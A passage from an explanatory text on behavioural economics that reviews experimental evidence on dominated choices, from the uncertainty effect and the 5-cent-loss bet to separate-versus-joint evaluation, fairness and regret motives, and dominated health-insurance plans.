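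Timing provides another test, because loss aversion can lead to a dominated ranking only if the applicant's expectations adjust to the ranking before the result arrives. School applicants may wait for months, but experimental participants often learn their result within minutes. Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge that their theory doesn't specify how quickly expectations adjust. If adjustment takes longer than a laboratory session, loss aversion can't explain the rankings that Dreyfuss and colleagues reanalysed. If it takes only minutes, shortening the wait for school results would do little to make rankings more honest. Loss aversion plausibly explains some of these rankings, but the fit alone can't show how many.

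### Lotteries priced below their worst prize

Kőszegi and Rabin also connect their model with a result from *The uncertainty effect* (2006), in which Gneezy, List and Wu found that people would pay less for a lottery than other people would pay for its worst prize. Expected utility and prospect theory both rule this out, since they place the value of a lottery between those of its worst and best prizes. The paper draws on more than 1,000 participants and includes real and hypothetical choices as well as field experiments.

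Ortmann, Prokosheva and colleagues (2007), in *Valuing a Risky Prospect Less than Its Worst Outcome*, describe the best-known version. Seven groups said how much they would pay for a lottery ticket that would win them a bookshop gift certificate worth either $50 or $100. The odds differed between groups, and at one extreme the $50 certificate was certain. These are the prices for that certificate and for the three lotteries that people valued below it:

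| Chance of $50 | Chance of $100 | Average price | Median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | $26.10 | $25 |
| 60% | 40% | $16.00 | $6 |
| 50% | 50% | $16.10 | $5 |
| 40% | 60% | $20.80 | $10 |

In a version where one person in twenty actually traded, the average price was $38 for the $50 certificate and $28 for the lottery with even odds. The effect disappeared when the same people priced both the certificates and the lottery. Gneezy and colleagues suggested that someone who sees only the lottery might think of it as a $75 certificate with some risk attached. That person might value a $75 certificate at $35, then subtract $20 for the risk.

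Disappointment could also lower the lottery's price, but it would have to be very strong. If people value certificates in proportion to their face value, the formula gives the even-odds lottery a value of 75 − 12.5·η(λ−1), compared with 50 for the sure certificate. To match the hypothetical prices, η(λ−1) would have to be about 3.5. If losses count twice as much as gains in ordinary bets, η must then be about 2.5, which means feelings about gains and losses would count 2.5 times as much as the certificates themselves.

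### Failed and successful replications

Ortmann and colleagues suspected that people had misread the question, taking a "50 percent chance at a $50 gift certificate" to mean that they could end up with nothing. In Prague, 32 students priced a lottery for a gift certificate worth 500 or 1,000 Czech crowns, described in a translation of the original wording. Another 32 priced a gift certificate that would be worth 500 or 1,000 crowns depending on a coin toss. The average price was 452 crowns with the original wording and 555 with the new one. No group priced the 500-crown certificate by itself, but people would hardly pay 555 crowns for it. The effect therefore seems to have disappeared with the new wording, although it may never have been present among these students, who offered high prices even with the original wording.

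Rydval, Ortmann and colleagues (2009), in *How certain is the uncertainty effect?*, then ran a fuller test with 150 students. The experimenter put two certificates in a bag while the students watched, and they stated what they would pay to draw one without looking. Other students priced the less valuable certificate. In the version with real money, every student's decision counted. The students also priced a guaranteed cash payment a year later, and a draw between two such payments. The table compares average prices with those in the original study, as a percentage of the face value of the worse prize:

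| | Worse prize for certain | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Gneezy and colleagues, hypothetical | 52% | 32% |
| Gneezy and colleagues, real money | 76% | 56% |
| Rydval and colleagues, hypothetical | 69% | 88% |
| Rydval and colleagues, real money | 63% | 84% |
| Rydval and colleagues, payment in a year | 48% | 79% |

Watching the certificates go into the bag made the lottery hard to misunderstand, and the effect did not appear in any of the three tasks. But the new study also used different students, a different language and a different bookshop from the original, so Rydval and colleagues did not claim that misunderstanding had caused the original result.

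Gideon Keren and Martijn Willemsen tested whether people had understood the lottery. Only 29–43% passed after a purely verbal description, compared with 69–87% after one that mentioned a coin flip or a spinner. Lottery prices seemed to fall below the price of the worst prize only among those who failed. Doron Sonsino, by contrast, found the effect within individuals in an online auction. Although bidders could see what they had already bid for each prize, 27% of them bid less for a lottery than for either of its prizes at least once.

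Uri Simonsohn examined why people value a lottery below its worst prize in *Direct Risk Aversion: Evidence From Risky Prospects Valued Below Their Worst Outcome* (2009), considering misunderstanding among other possible causes. According to Rydval and colleagues, Simonsohn made the instructions clearer and still found the effect with every pair of prizes. In a related experiment, between 79% and 92% of people understood the lottery, depending on the test. If nearly everybody understood it, misunderstanding can't easily explain a large fall in the average price.

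More recent surveys partly support both sides. In *Is an Uncertain Prospect Less Preferred Than Its Worst Possible Outcome?*, Ahler and Sood (2023) offered people a choice between $25 in cash and an Amazon gift card. Among the 674 people in their first survey who passed an attention check, 37% took the cash when the alternative was a $50 card, and 62% took it when the alternative was a lottery for a $50 or $100 card. Adding a sentence that guaranteed at least a $50 card reduced the 62% to 45%.

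In a second survey of 814 people, 24% took the cash over the $50 card and 40% took it over the lottery. But only 21% took the cash over the lottery when Ahler and Sood explained that, of every 100 people who played, 50 would win a $50 card and 50 would win a $100 card. The result reversed when people chose how to receive a real bonus, with 64% preferring 25 cents in cash to a 50-cent card and 48% preferring it to a card worth either 50 cents or $1.

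Gneezy and colleagues had found the effect with real money, so real money alone does not remove it. The bonus question also described the alternative as a gift card whose value depended on a coin toss, much like the reworded question in Prague. The version with 100 players likewise began with a gift card instead of a lottery. Perhaps people think of a gift card as something they will receive and a lottery as something they may lose.

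The type of question may also matter. Moon and Nelson (2015), in *The Uncertain Value of Uncertainty*, found that people seem to dislike risk irrationally when they name a price, but did not find the effect when people made choices. But Gneezy and colleagues did find it with choices, as did Ahler and Sood, so asking for prices can't be the only cause.

### Suspicion of odd transactions

Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2016) later proposed a different explanation in *When Risk is Weird*, arguing that people pay less when a sale has unexplained features. In the original studies, one group bought a gift card and the other bought something much stranger, such as a ticket or a coin flip that would decide which card they got. A buyer who can't see why a shop would sell cards this way may suspect that the seller knows something the buyer doesn't.

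To separate oddness from risk, they made some sales odd but not risky. In one experiment, people imagined paying to open a locked box and take a gift card from it. The cards in the box were either labelled or unlabelled, so that some people knew which card they would get and others didn't. In another, people imagined buying a token and exchanging it for a card. These were the average prices for Target cards, together with those from a laboratory experiment in which 219 people priced Amazon cards and one in twenty traded for real:

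| | $50 card | $50 or $100 card, even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical, bought outright | $43.50 | Not tested |
| Hypothetical, token | $31.64 | $37.23 |
| Hypothetical, locked box | $29.44 | $25.23 |
| Real money, bought outright | $38.70 | Not tested |
| Real money, locked box | $30.47 | $39.24 |

Putting a $50 card in a locked box lowered its price by $14 in the hypothetical experiment and by $8 in the real one, although the buyer ran no risk. Adding risk to the locked box lowered the hypothetical price by another $4, which could easily be due to chance. In the real experiment, adding risk raised the price by almost $9, as expected, since the card might be worth twice as much. The direct dislike of risk that Gneezy and colleagues proposed therefore seems to explain little of the effect.

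Disappointment does not explain the low price of lotteries any better. In other experiments, the lottery was between a $50 Walmart card and a $50 Target card, which are so close in value that neither outcome should be very disappointing. People who bought the cards outright would pay an average of $39.37 for the one they valued less, but the price of the lottery was only $25.80.

Mislavsky and Simonsohn acknowledge that they couldn't measure the effect of risk in an ordinary sale. Every risky sale they had was odd too, because a gift card of unknown value is itself hard to explain. Suspicion also doesn't easily explain why a sentence guaranteeing at least $50 made so much difference to Ahler and Sood's respondents, since the sentence gave no reason for the lottery. Misunderstanding and suspicion probably both contribute, in proportions that depend on the wording. The low prices mostly reflect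 people's reactions to an unfamiliar offer, and are weak evidence that people would knowingly choose a lottery's worst prize over the lottery itself.

### Testing for a taste for certainty

Money gambles with stated odds raise fewer suspicions. Andreoni and Sprenger (2010), in *Uncertainty Equivalents*, used them to test whether people value certainty itself. Suppose a gamble pays $10 with probability p and otherwise $30. Its uncertainty equivalent is the probability q at which a person would be equally happy with a second gamble that pays $30 with probability q and otherwise nothing. A better first gamble should have a higher q.

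In expected utility theory, if u(0) = 0, then

p·u(10) + (1−p)·u(30) = q·u(30),

so that

q = 1 − p·[1 − u(10)/u(30)].

A graph of q against p is therefore a straight line sloping down, whatever the person's attitude to risk. Three other theories imply different shapes:

- In cumulative prospect theory, q falls more and more steeply as p approaches 1, because people overweight the last small chance of $30 and then lose it.
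- Disappointment aversion means that people dislike results that fall short of what they expected. It implies a curve that flattens as p rises, and that may turn upwards near certainty.
- In the u–v model, people have a direct taste for certainty. Money has utility u(x) in a gamble and a higher utility v(x) when it is certain, so the line is straight until it jumps up at p = 1.

Giving extra utility to certain outcomes violates dominance, because a person can then prefer a sure $10 to a gamble that pays either $10 or $30. Suppose that an outcome x has utility u(x) = x in a gamble, and that certainty adds 10%, so a sure x has utility v(x) = 1.1x. A sure $10 then has a utility of 11, while a gamble with a 98% chance of $10 and a 2% chance of $30 has an expected utility of 10.4. This person would choose the sure $10, even though the gamble pays at least $10 and might pay $20 more.

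Disappointment aversion can produce the same choice. A gamble between $10 and $30 is a guaranteed $10 plus a chance of $20 more, so the condition for refusing a small enough chance is again that η(λ−1) is greater than 1. In earlier models of disappointment by David Bell, by Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, and by Faruk Gul, people compare results with a single expected value instead of with every possible prize. Loomes, Sugden and Gul restricted their models so that nobody would violate dominance, but Bell did not.

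Andreoni and Sprenger tested these predictions on 76 students at the University of California, San Diego. The prizes were $10 and $30, $30 and $50, or $10 and $50, and p took eight values from 5% to 100%. For each of the 24 gambles, students saw a list of q values rising in small steps and marked where they would switch from the gamble to the q chance of the larger prize. They then received the outcome of one randomly selected choice in cash.

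Expected utility fit the answers well when p was 75% or less, where they lay close to a straight line. It failed for about 40% of the students when p was 95% or more. The failure was clearest with prizes of $10 and $30. A straight line through the average answers at 5% and 75% would reach a q of about 48% when the $10 was certain, but the actual average was 54%. That was slightly higher than the average for a 95% chance of $10 and a 5% chance of $30, so the students as a group valued a sure $10 more than the gamble that dominates it. With the other pairs of prizes, the averages were consistent with dominance.

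Each student had three opportunities to rate certainty above the matching 95% gamble, one for each pair of prizes. They did so 17.5% of the time, and violated dominance in 4.3% of comparisons that didn't involve certainty. Twenty-nine students, or 38%, rated certainty higher at least once. These students don't necessarily have a settled preference for dominated options. If every student had violated dominance at random 17.5% of the time, about 44% would have done so at least once in three comparisons. An error of one row could also produce a violation, since the two gambles are so close in value.

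Random slips are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the violations were correlated with the students' other choices. Andreoni and Sprenger also elicited the students' certainty equivalents for various chances of $30. Students who violated dominance more often at certainty tended to accept smaller sure amounts in place of a good chance of winning, as people who like certainty should. The correlations were modest, between −0.21 and −0.25 for chances of 75% or more. The violations were also indirect, because students compared each gamble with chances of the larger prize and never compared a sure $10 with the gamble that dominates it. Andreoni and Sprenger expected fewer violations in a direct comparison.

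The shape of the answers is clearly evidence against cumulative prospect theory, which implies a bend in the opposite direction. It is harder to choose between disappointment aversion and the u–v model. The answers curved even when p was 75% or less, which favours disappointment aversion, but the curve was so slight that a straight line fitted almost as well. Andreoni and Sprenger preferred the u–v model because it is simpler. If disappointment aversion is the explanation, it must be a version that allows dominance violations, like those of Bell and of Kőszegi and Rabin.

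The preference for certainty in this experiment is too small to explain the uncertainty effect. The average q was 54% instead of 48%, so certainty made $10 worth about 12% more. To match the hypothetical prices for the bookshop certificates, it would have to make a $50 certificate worth more than twice as much as the same certificate in a lottery. An η(λ−1) of 3.5 fails too, because it would bend the students' answers sharply at every probability.

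When the students stated the sure amounts they valued as much as different chances of winning $30, their answers produced prospect theory's usual probability weighting curve, with an estimated γ of 0.73 compared with Tversky and Kahneman's 0.61. The same students showed no such curve when both options were risky. The curve from the sure amounts was also more pronounced among students who violated dominance more often when one option was certain. Researchers who estimate decision weights by comparing gambles with sure amounts may therefore be misinterpreting a modest preference for certainty as a distortion of probabilities.

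## Emotion and options valued one at a time

A person who refuses a small chance of a prize to avoid disappointment is treating a feeling as one of the results of the choice. People can also judge an option by how good it feels instead of working out what it is worth. If they want only money, and a feeling leads them to value the worse of two gambles more highly, they have violated dominance. But people who give up money to punish unfairness or avoid regret may be getting something they want more than the money, so their choice may not violate dominance.

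The affect heuristic is the habit of judging by feeling. Slovic, Finucane and colleagues define affect in *The affect heuristic* (2007) as the sense that something is good or bad, like the quick feeling that the word "treasure" evokes. Relying on such a feeling is fast and often good enough. But the feeling depends on what else people see, so making a gamble slightly worse can make it feel better.

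### The 5-cent loss

Bateman, Dent and colleagues (2007), in *The Affect Heuristic and the Attractiveness of Simple Gambles*, asked University of Oregon students to rate a bet's attractiveness from 0 (not at all) to 20 (extremely). One group rated a 7/36 chance of winning $9, with nothing lost otherwise, at 9.4 on average. Another group saw the same bet with a 5-cent loss otherwise and rated it 14.9. With a 25-cent loss, the average was 11.7. The bet with no loss statewise dominates the other two, since it has the same chance of the same win and a better outcome otherwise. British students who saw the amounts in pounds and pence gave average ratings of 9.3 with no loss, 13.2 with a 5p loss and 12.6 with a 25p loss.

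Bateman and colleagues attribute this to how easily people can judge whether a number is good. Probabilities run from 0 to 1, so 7/36 is plainly a poor chance, but the value of $9 is harder to judge. A waiter would be glad of it as a tip on a $30 bill, but an employee might resent it as a rise on a monthly salary of $2,000. With nothing to compare it with, people give the $9 little weight, and the poor odds determine their rating. Next to a loss of 5 cents, $9 looks large and feels good, so people give it more weight.

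Two other results support this account. In a pilot study, the average rating of a bet rose from 6.4 to 14.0 as the chance of winning rose from 7/36 to 28/36, but only from 9.4 to 10.8 as the prize rose from $3 to $12. Bateman and colleagues later asked people how they felt about the $9. On a nine-point scale, only 9% of those who saw the plain bet gave it one of the top two ratings, compared with 44% of those who saw the bet with the 5-cent loss. In related work, the effect came mainly from the more numerate participants, presumably because comparing $9 with 5 cents affected them more.

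McKenzie and Sher offer a different explanation in *Gamble evaluation and evoked reference sets*. A rating of 12 means little until a person has decided what would deserve a 0 or a 20. People may call a woman of 5 feet 7 inches "somewhat tall" and a man of the same height "somewhat short" without thinking that the woman is taller. Similarly, a bet with no possible loss may bring to mind other bets with no possible loss, and a small chance of $9 is mediocre among those. A bet with a possible loss brings to mind bets that lose people money, and risking 5 cents to win $9 is excellent by that standard. On this account, two people can give the bets very different ratings while valuing them about equally.

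To test this, McKenzie and Sher turned the $9 into a loss. If the 5 cents makes $9 more vivid, adding it should make a possible loss of $9 feel worse. Instead, the average rating improved from −6.5 to −2.4 on a scale from −10 to 10. They also varied only the wording of the plain bet. People rated the bet 8.1 when its other outcome was "win $0.00" and 14.1 when it was "lose $0.00", which was higher than the 10.9 for a loss of 5 cents. Bateman and colleagues had found a similar difference and attributed it to the more positive tone of losing nothing, which is a different explanation from the vividness of $9.

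Prices and choices don't depend on how people read a rating scale, so they are a better guide to whether people value the worse bet more. The results are mixed. In Oregon, 61% preferred the bet with the 5-cent loss to a sure $2, and 33% preferred the plain bet to a sure $2. With a sure $4, the shares were 36% and 30%, a difference that could be due to chance. McKenzie and Sher found differences in the same direction in two experiments with a sure $2 (45% against 33%, and 49% against 44%), but neither difference was reliable. Of two further choice experiments, one found an effect and one did not. When McKenzie and Sher asked for the most that people would pay, the averages, after excluding a few people who offered more than the $9 prize, were $2.84 with the loss and $2.80 without it. The small loss clearly raises ratings of the bet, but there is much less evidence that it makes people willing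 to pay more for the bet.

### Prices for gambles that may pay nothing

People name higher prices for some dominated gambles than for the gambles that dominate them. In the examples described earlier, both gambles offered a 95% chance of $96, and many people put a higher price on the one that otherwise paid nothing than on the one that otherwise paid $24. Mellers and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked people to imagine owning a gamble and to name the lowest price at which they would sell it. In one group, 54% asked more for a 95% chance of $83.50 and otherwise nothing than for the same chance of $83.50 and otherwise $31.50, and 28% asked less. The pattern held when the main prize was $960, with an average price $44.20 higher when the other outcome was nothing than when it was $240.

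Their explanation concerns weights more than feelings. Suppose that a person values a gamble as

V = (1 − s)·Y + s·X,

where Y is the larger prize, X is the smaller one and s is the weight on the smaller one. Mellers and colleagues propose that s is lower when X is zero than when X is some other small prize with the same probability. If s is 0.3 for $24 and 0.2 for zero, the gamble with $24 is worth 0.7 × 96 + 0.3 × 24 = 74.4, and the gamble with nothing is worth 0.8 × 96 = 76.8. With these prizes, the worse gamble comes out ahead whenever the weight on zero is less than three-quarters of the weight on $24. One possible reason for the lower weight is that zero drops out of the arithmetic. Anyone averaging the prizes can multiply $96 by its weight and stop there.

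Only 20% of people priced a gamble higher when its other outcome was a $5.40 loss instead of $0, and 61% priced it lower. This counts against the explanation that $83.50 feels better next to $0 than next to $31.50, because a loss should then make it feel better still. The result agrees with McKenzie and Sher's finding that the 5-cent loss adds almost nothing to what people will pay.

The violations nearly disappear when people choose directly between the two gambles. In a study by Birnbaum and Sutton that used the $96 gambles, only 5 of 72 people chose the gamble with a $0 outcome over the one with a $24 outcome, although the $0 gamble was still priced higher in the same study. Those five may just have been careless. Rieskamp and colleagues describe an experiment in which people changed about one answer in ten when they saw the same pairs of gambles again in a later session.

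People seem to make this mistake a little less often when something helps them notice the comparison. When Mellers and colleagues gave people 20 gambles to price instead of 152, 31% priced the worse $96 gamble higher and 45% priced it lower. Financial incentives helped less. The researchers told one group that each person would play whichever of two gambles they had priced higher. In that group, 36% still priced the worse one higher, compared with 45% of unpaid participants, a difference that could be due to chance. When the experimenter later showed the paid participants their own prices, only one went on defending a violation, and most of the others said they had made a mistake.

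### Smaller sets at higher prices

The same thing happens with ordinary goods. Hsee (1998), in *Less Is Better*, asked students what they would pay for a dinner service in a clearance sale. The smaller set had 24 intact pieces: eight dinner plates, eight bowls and eight dessert plates. The larger set had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken, so it had seven more usable pieces. Students who saw only the smaller set offered an average of $32.69, and those who saw only the larger one offered $23.25.

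Researchers call this separate evaluation, because each person judges one option without seeing the other. In joint evaluation, each person sees both. When students saw both sets, they offered slightly more for the larger one. Hsee explains the reversal by arguing that some features are hard to judge without a comparison. Most people don't know whether 31 intact pieces is a lot for a dinner service, but they do know that broken saucers are bad, so they judge the set mainly by its breakages. When they see the sets side by side, they can tell that the larger one has more intact pieces, 31 against 24. In a similar experiment, people who saw only one serving of ice cream offered more for 7 ounces overflowing a small cup than for 8 ounces in a cup that was too big for it. The preference reversed when people saw the two together.

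Students might answer more carefully if they had to pay, so List (2002), in *Preference Reversals of a Different Kind*, tested the question in a market for sports cards, where people bid their own money. One lot had ten baseball cards with a catalogue value of about $15, and the other had the same ten plus three in poor condition, worth about $18 in total. Alevy, List and Adamowicz (2010), in *How Can Behavioral Economics Inform Non-Market Valuation?*, reprint those results and add a second experiment in which they removed the labels showing each card's professional grade. In both experiments the organiser picked one bid at random, and everyone who had bid more bought the cards at that price. A bid decided whether someone bought but not what they paid, so it was best to bid what the cards were worth to them.

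These are the average ratings, offers and bids, with the results for card collectors who were not dealers:

| | Better option, seen alone | Worse option, seen alone | Better option, both seen | Worse option, both seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet without or with a 5p loss (0–20) | 9.3 | 13.2 | 13.1 | 9.8 |
| Ice cream | $1.66 | $2.26 | $1.85 | $1.56 |
| Dinner service | $23.25 | $32.69 | $32.03 | $29.70 |
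| Graded cards | $3.06 | $4.86 | $4.52 | $3.72 |
| Ungraded cards | $1.82 | $4.05 | $3.32 | $2.89 |

Dealers who saw just one lot bid only slightly more for the smaller lot than for the larger one, and the difference could be due to chance. They presumably knew what the cards were worth without a comparison.

A buyer might also take three shabby cards as a sign that the other ten are worse than they look. The grades should have ruled this out in the first experiment, since an independent grader had assessed every card. But the gap between the lots was larger without the grades. Alevy and colleagues take this as support for Hsee's explanation, because the value of the cards was then harder to judge. The larger gap is also consistent with some buyers reasonably inferring from the shabby cards that the others were of lower quality.

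### What separate prices can and cannot show

Hsee writes that valuing the smaller set more highly in separate evaluation is not, strictly speaking, a violation of dominance, because only the experimenter knows that one set is better. Because the prices came from separate groups, they reveal an inconsistency but don't show that anyone would pick the smaller set when shown both. Each person's price depended on a standard of comparison, and seeing both sets gives them a new one.

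When Alevy and colleagues let people pay $3 for either lot of ungraded cards, 19 of 20 collectors took the larger one, as did 23 of 25 in List's original experiment. All 28 dealers in the two experiments also took the larger lot. Nearly all the collectors therefore preferred thirteen cards to ten when choosing between them, contrary to what the separate bids would suggest.

Comparing groups can also mislead when the groups have seen different gambles beforehand. Mellers and colleagues report that one group offered an average of $5.24 for a gamble with a 60% chance of winning $31.50 and a 40% chance of losing $9.70. Another group offered $3.92 for the same gamble with a loss of only $5.40. The first group had mostly seen poor gambles, while the second had mostly seen good ones. Within each group, people priced the gamble with the smaller loss higher.

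Separate evaluation can still cost people money. Someone who would bid $4.86 for ten cards but only $3.06 for thirteen will turn down the thirteen at $4, yet would buy ten of those same cards at that price, so a seller could make the sale by removing three. Hsee adds that separate judgements may predict people's later satisfaction better than joint ones, because people usually live with one option at a time. Someone enjoying an overflowing cup of ice cream, for example, isn't thinking about how it would look in a bigger cup.

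In *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023) repeated three of Hsee's studies with 403 people, using plans they had fixed in advance (preregistered). When each person saw only one option, the lesser option again received higher valuations. The difference was 0.76 standard deviations for the dinner service, compared with 0.97 in the original, and 0.32 for the ice cream, compared with 0.74. But when people saw both dinner services, their preference for the larger one was only 0.09 standard deviations, and it could have been zero.

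That result fits poorly with Hsee's explanation, which implies that people will recognize the better set once they can compare the two. *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (SIPS, 2025), a conference talk about the replication, raised the possibility that the supposed mechanism is wrong. Perhaps some people don't want nine broken pieces to throw away, or suspect that a set with so many breakages has been badly treated. For them the larger set is not clearly better, so paying less for it is consistent with their preferences. The card experiments are stronger evidence of an inconsistency, because nearly everyone who had to choose between the two lots took the larger one.

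### Paying for fairness, out of envy or to avoid regret

In the ultimatum game one player proposes how to split a sum, say $10, and the other accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, neither gets anything. Responders in experiments often reject offers as low as $2. The argument that this is a dominated choice runs as follows:

1. Accepting gives the responder $2, and rejecting gives them nothing.
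2. Only the responder's own money matters to them.
3. Accepting is therefore better in the one respect that counts, so it dominates rejecting.

The rules of the game guarantee the payoffs, but nothing guarantees that responders care only about their own money. In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a model in which people also dislike inequality. For someone who has no more than the other player, utility is

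U = own money − α·(other player's money − own money),

where α measures how much they mind being behind. Accepting $2 out of $10 gives a utility of 2 − 6α, and rejecting it gives zero. Anyone with an α above 1/3 is better off rejecting, by their own standards.

Envy can also lead people to pay to make someone else poorer. In a 2001 experiment by Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald, most participants gave up some of their own money to destroy other people's. Suppose one player has $10, another has $16, and the poorer player can pay $1 to destroy $4 of the other's money. Keeping the dollar dominates if only one's own money counts. In the model, keeping it gives 10 − 6α and paying gives 9 − 3α, so the player should pay if α is above 1/3. Envy is a less attractive motive than fairness, but someone who acts on it hasn't made an error of judgment.

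The argument from regret depends on what people will find out. In a raffle with 1,000 tickets and one prize, suppose the organiser offers 10p to anyone who will swap their ticket for another. Both tickets have the same chance of winning, so swapping stochastically dominates keeping the ticket in terms of money. But people who swap may later see their old number win, while those who keep their ticket need never learn which number they turned down. Swapping therefore carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of regret at having given away the winner. Refusing the 10p makes sense for people who would pay more than £100 to avoid that regret, as they well might if the prize is large.

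Maya Bar-Hillel and Efrat Neter reported in 1996 that many people refused to swap one lottery ticket for another even for a small bonus, although most would happily swap pens. Regret is one possible reason. Another is that they misjudge the odds. Jane Risen and Thomas Gilovich later found that people tend to think a ticket is more likely to win once they have given it away.

### Can a motive excuse any choice?

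Fairness, envy and regret face the same objection as invented attributes, because if we can add such motives freely, we can justify any choice. They are useful explanations only if they also rule some choices out.

Under the model of inequality, a responder who rejects $2 out of $10 must have an α of at least 1/3, and someone with a higher α should also pay the dollar to destroy $4 in the example above. If most people who reject low offers refuse to pay, dislike of being behind can't be their main reason. There is some evidence that people also object to being treated unfairly. Sally Blount found in 1995 that they would accept lower offers from a random device than from another person, although the gap in money was the same.

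Regret also has limits as an explanation. If one option pays at least as much as another in every state, a person who takes it can never wish they had taken the other. So regret cannot explain why anyone would prefer the bet with the 5-cent loss to the plain bet. It can explain why people keep a raffle ticket, but only because each ticket wins on a different draw.

Joint evaluation helps to test other explanations, such as the idea that people rate the bet with the 5-cent loss more highly because they enjoy risking a little money. Bateman and colleagues considered this idea and pointed out that people who saw both bets rated the plain one higher. If people enjoyed the risk, they should still have preferred the bet with the loss when they saw both.

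The weight people give to fairness can also depend on whether they see options separately or together. Hsee describes a 1994 study by Max Bazerman and colleagues in which MBA students judged hypothetical job offers. Some jobs paid more, but less than the company paid similar people, while others offered a lower salary that was the same for everyone. Students found the equal-pay offers more acceptable when they judged offers separately, but found the better-paid ones more acceptable when they judged them together. Hsee regards fairness as a legitimate reason to take a lower salary, since unequal pay may affect a person's standing and relations with colleagues. That seems right, but a student who takes the better-paid job after seeing both was evidently not willing to give up that much money for fairness. Students who judged offers separately may have relied on colleagues' pay because, like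 the broken saucers, it was easy to judge, while the salary itself was not.

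## Limited knowledge and attention in insurance, saving and debt

Judging a dinner service by its broken saucers takes less effort than counting the intact pieces. In the 1950s Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist, built a theory of choice around such ways of saving effort. He described people's rationality as bounded because he thought they lack the knowledge and the capacity to calculate that standard theory assumes. In standard theory, people know all their options, can work out the consequences of each and choose the best.

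In Simon's account, people look at options one at a time and take the first that reaches their aspiration level, the standard they consider good enough. Simon called this satisficing. People raise the standard when good options are easy to find and lower it when they are scarce. They also use simple rules instead of calculating. How well these methods work depends on the environment.

Any of these habits can lead to a dominated choice, for example when employees choose a health plan. The premium is the plan's price, and the deductible is the amount of medical bills the employee must pay each year before the insurance pays anything. An employee who reads only the first ten plans on a long list may never see the one that dominates their choice. Someone who wants a premium under $200 a month and a deductible of $500 or less may stop at a plan that meets both conditions, even though the next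 one offers the same cover for $20 less. Someone who follows the rule that people in poor health need a low deductible may never compare the extra premium with the bills it would save.

As with narrow bracketing, people who choose dominated options to save effort should do so less often when more money is at stake or the comparison is easier. But people who don't understand the options may do as badly with large sums as with small ones, and a shorter list won't help them much.

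### Paying $630 to save at most $500

In *Choose to Lose* (2017), Saurabh Bhargava, George Loewenstein and Justin Sydnor studied the health plans that 23,894 employees chose at a large US firm. The plans differed only in their premiums and in how much of the medical bills employees had to pay, so nobody could prefer one for its doctors or hospitals. *Health Insurance and the Affliction of Choice* (Bhargava, 2015) describes how employees built their own plan from 48 possible combinations by choosing one of four deductibles between $350 and $1,000, one of two rates for sharing bills above the deductible, one of three yearly limits on what they could pay, and one of two fees for a doctor's visit.

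Employees who took a $500 deductible instead of a $1,000 one paid $630 more in premiums. Suppose that both plans leave the employee 10% of the bills above the deductible:

| Medical bills in the year | Employee pays with $500 deductible | Employee pays with $1,000 deductible | Saved on bills | Saved after extra premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | −$630 |
| $500 | $500 | $500 | $0 | −$630 |
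| $1,000 | $550 | $1,000 | $450 | −$180 |
| $5,000 | $950 | $1,400 | $450 | −$180 |

The lower deductible could save employees at most $500, the difference between the two deductibles, whatever the sharing rate. It therefore left them at least $130 worse off at every level of medical spending. On average, it saved them $230 on bills but left them $400 worse off overall.

These figures ignore tax. Premiums come out of untaxed pay, so at a tax rate of 25% the extra $630 costs about $470, and an employee who pays large bills out of taxed income could end up paying slightly less overall. Bhargava found that 61% of employees chose a plan that was dominated before tax, and 55% chose one that was dominated after tax. The excess cost equaled 24% of the premiums they paid. Low-income employees were more likely to choose dominated plans, and most employees did not switch to a better one the following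 year. Neither caution nor an expectation of poor health can explain these choices, because the plan with the higher premium cost more overall even for people with very large bills.

### Shorter menus and clearer ones

Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor then gave hypothetical choices to about 4,000 US adults to find out why. To test whether the size of the menu was the cause, they cut it to four plans that differed only in deductible and premium. This helped a little, but most people still chose a dominated plan. Comparing four pairs of numbers takes very little time, so the effort of searching can't be the main cause.

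Most participants also could not work out basic differences in value between plans. When the researchers explained what the plans would cost, many people stopped choosing the dominated ones. People who were knowingly paying extra to avoid a high deductible should not have switched, because the explanation did not change the deductibles. The researchers concluded that people chose dominated plans mainly because they did not understand health insurance.

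Bhargava suggests that people picked a deductible to suit their health and tolerance for risk, rather than at random, but didn't compare what the plans were worth. That rule would serve them well if the extra premium for a low deductible were close to the value of the extra cover, but at this firm the extra premium was far higher.

Leive, Friedberg and Davis (2024), in *Links Between Puzzles in Household Finance*, ran a similar experiment in which employees of a large public university chose among three imaginary plans. The plan with the highest deductible cost $142 a month less than the one with the lowest, and the employer also put $750 into a savings account for medical bills. Of those who first saw a table of premiums, deductibles and other terms, 55.2% chose a dominated plan, compared with 45.7% of those who first saw a bar graph of the total cost at three levels of medical spending.

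The graph removed only about a sixth of the violations. Lining up lottery tickets had worked far better, but in that case the better lottery paid at least as much as the other on every ticket. The high-deductible plan dominated only in the second-order sense, and readers of the graph still had to weigh three scenarios. A second version of the graph added the retirement savings that people could build up over 20 years by taking a cheaper plan and investing the difference. Leive and colleagues hoped it would encourage people to consider insurance and saving together instead of bracketing them narrowly, but people who saw it chose no better than those who saw the table.

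### Why employers offer dominated plans

Liu and Sydnor (2020), in *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans*, used a national survey of employers to find out how common it is for one health plan on an employer's menu to dominate another. They compared the high-deductible plan with the lower-deductible plan at firms that offered both. On average, the employee's premium was $604 lower with the high-deductible plan, and the employer paid $520 into an account for the employee's medical costs. The maximum an employee could owe in medical bills was $684 higher. On average, therefore, even an employee who owed the maximum would be about $440 better off with the high-deductible plan, although it looked riskier.

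Liu and Sydnor estimated employees' costs under high- and low-deductible health plans at 331 firms in 2015. At 37% of firms, the high-deductible plan was cheaper at every level of medical spending. The share rises to 53% when it includes firms where the high-deductible plan second-order stochastically dominated the low-deductible one. Only 32% of firms offered an ordinary trade-off, in which the high-deductible plan had a lower premium but left people with large bills worse off. The average employee would save an expected $569 a year by choosing the high-deductible plan, and $1,121 at firms where it was always cheaper. Even at firms where it was always cheaper, only 47% of employees were in high-deductible plans.

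The survey doesn't record which doctors and hospitals each plan covers. Liu and Sydnor assume that the high-deductible plan's network is at least as good as the low-deductible plan's, and earlier studies of single firms support this assumption. Where it is false, an employee might have a sound reason to pay more for the low-deductible plan.

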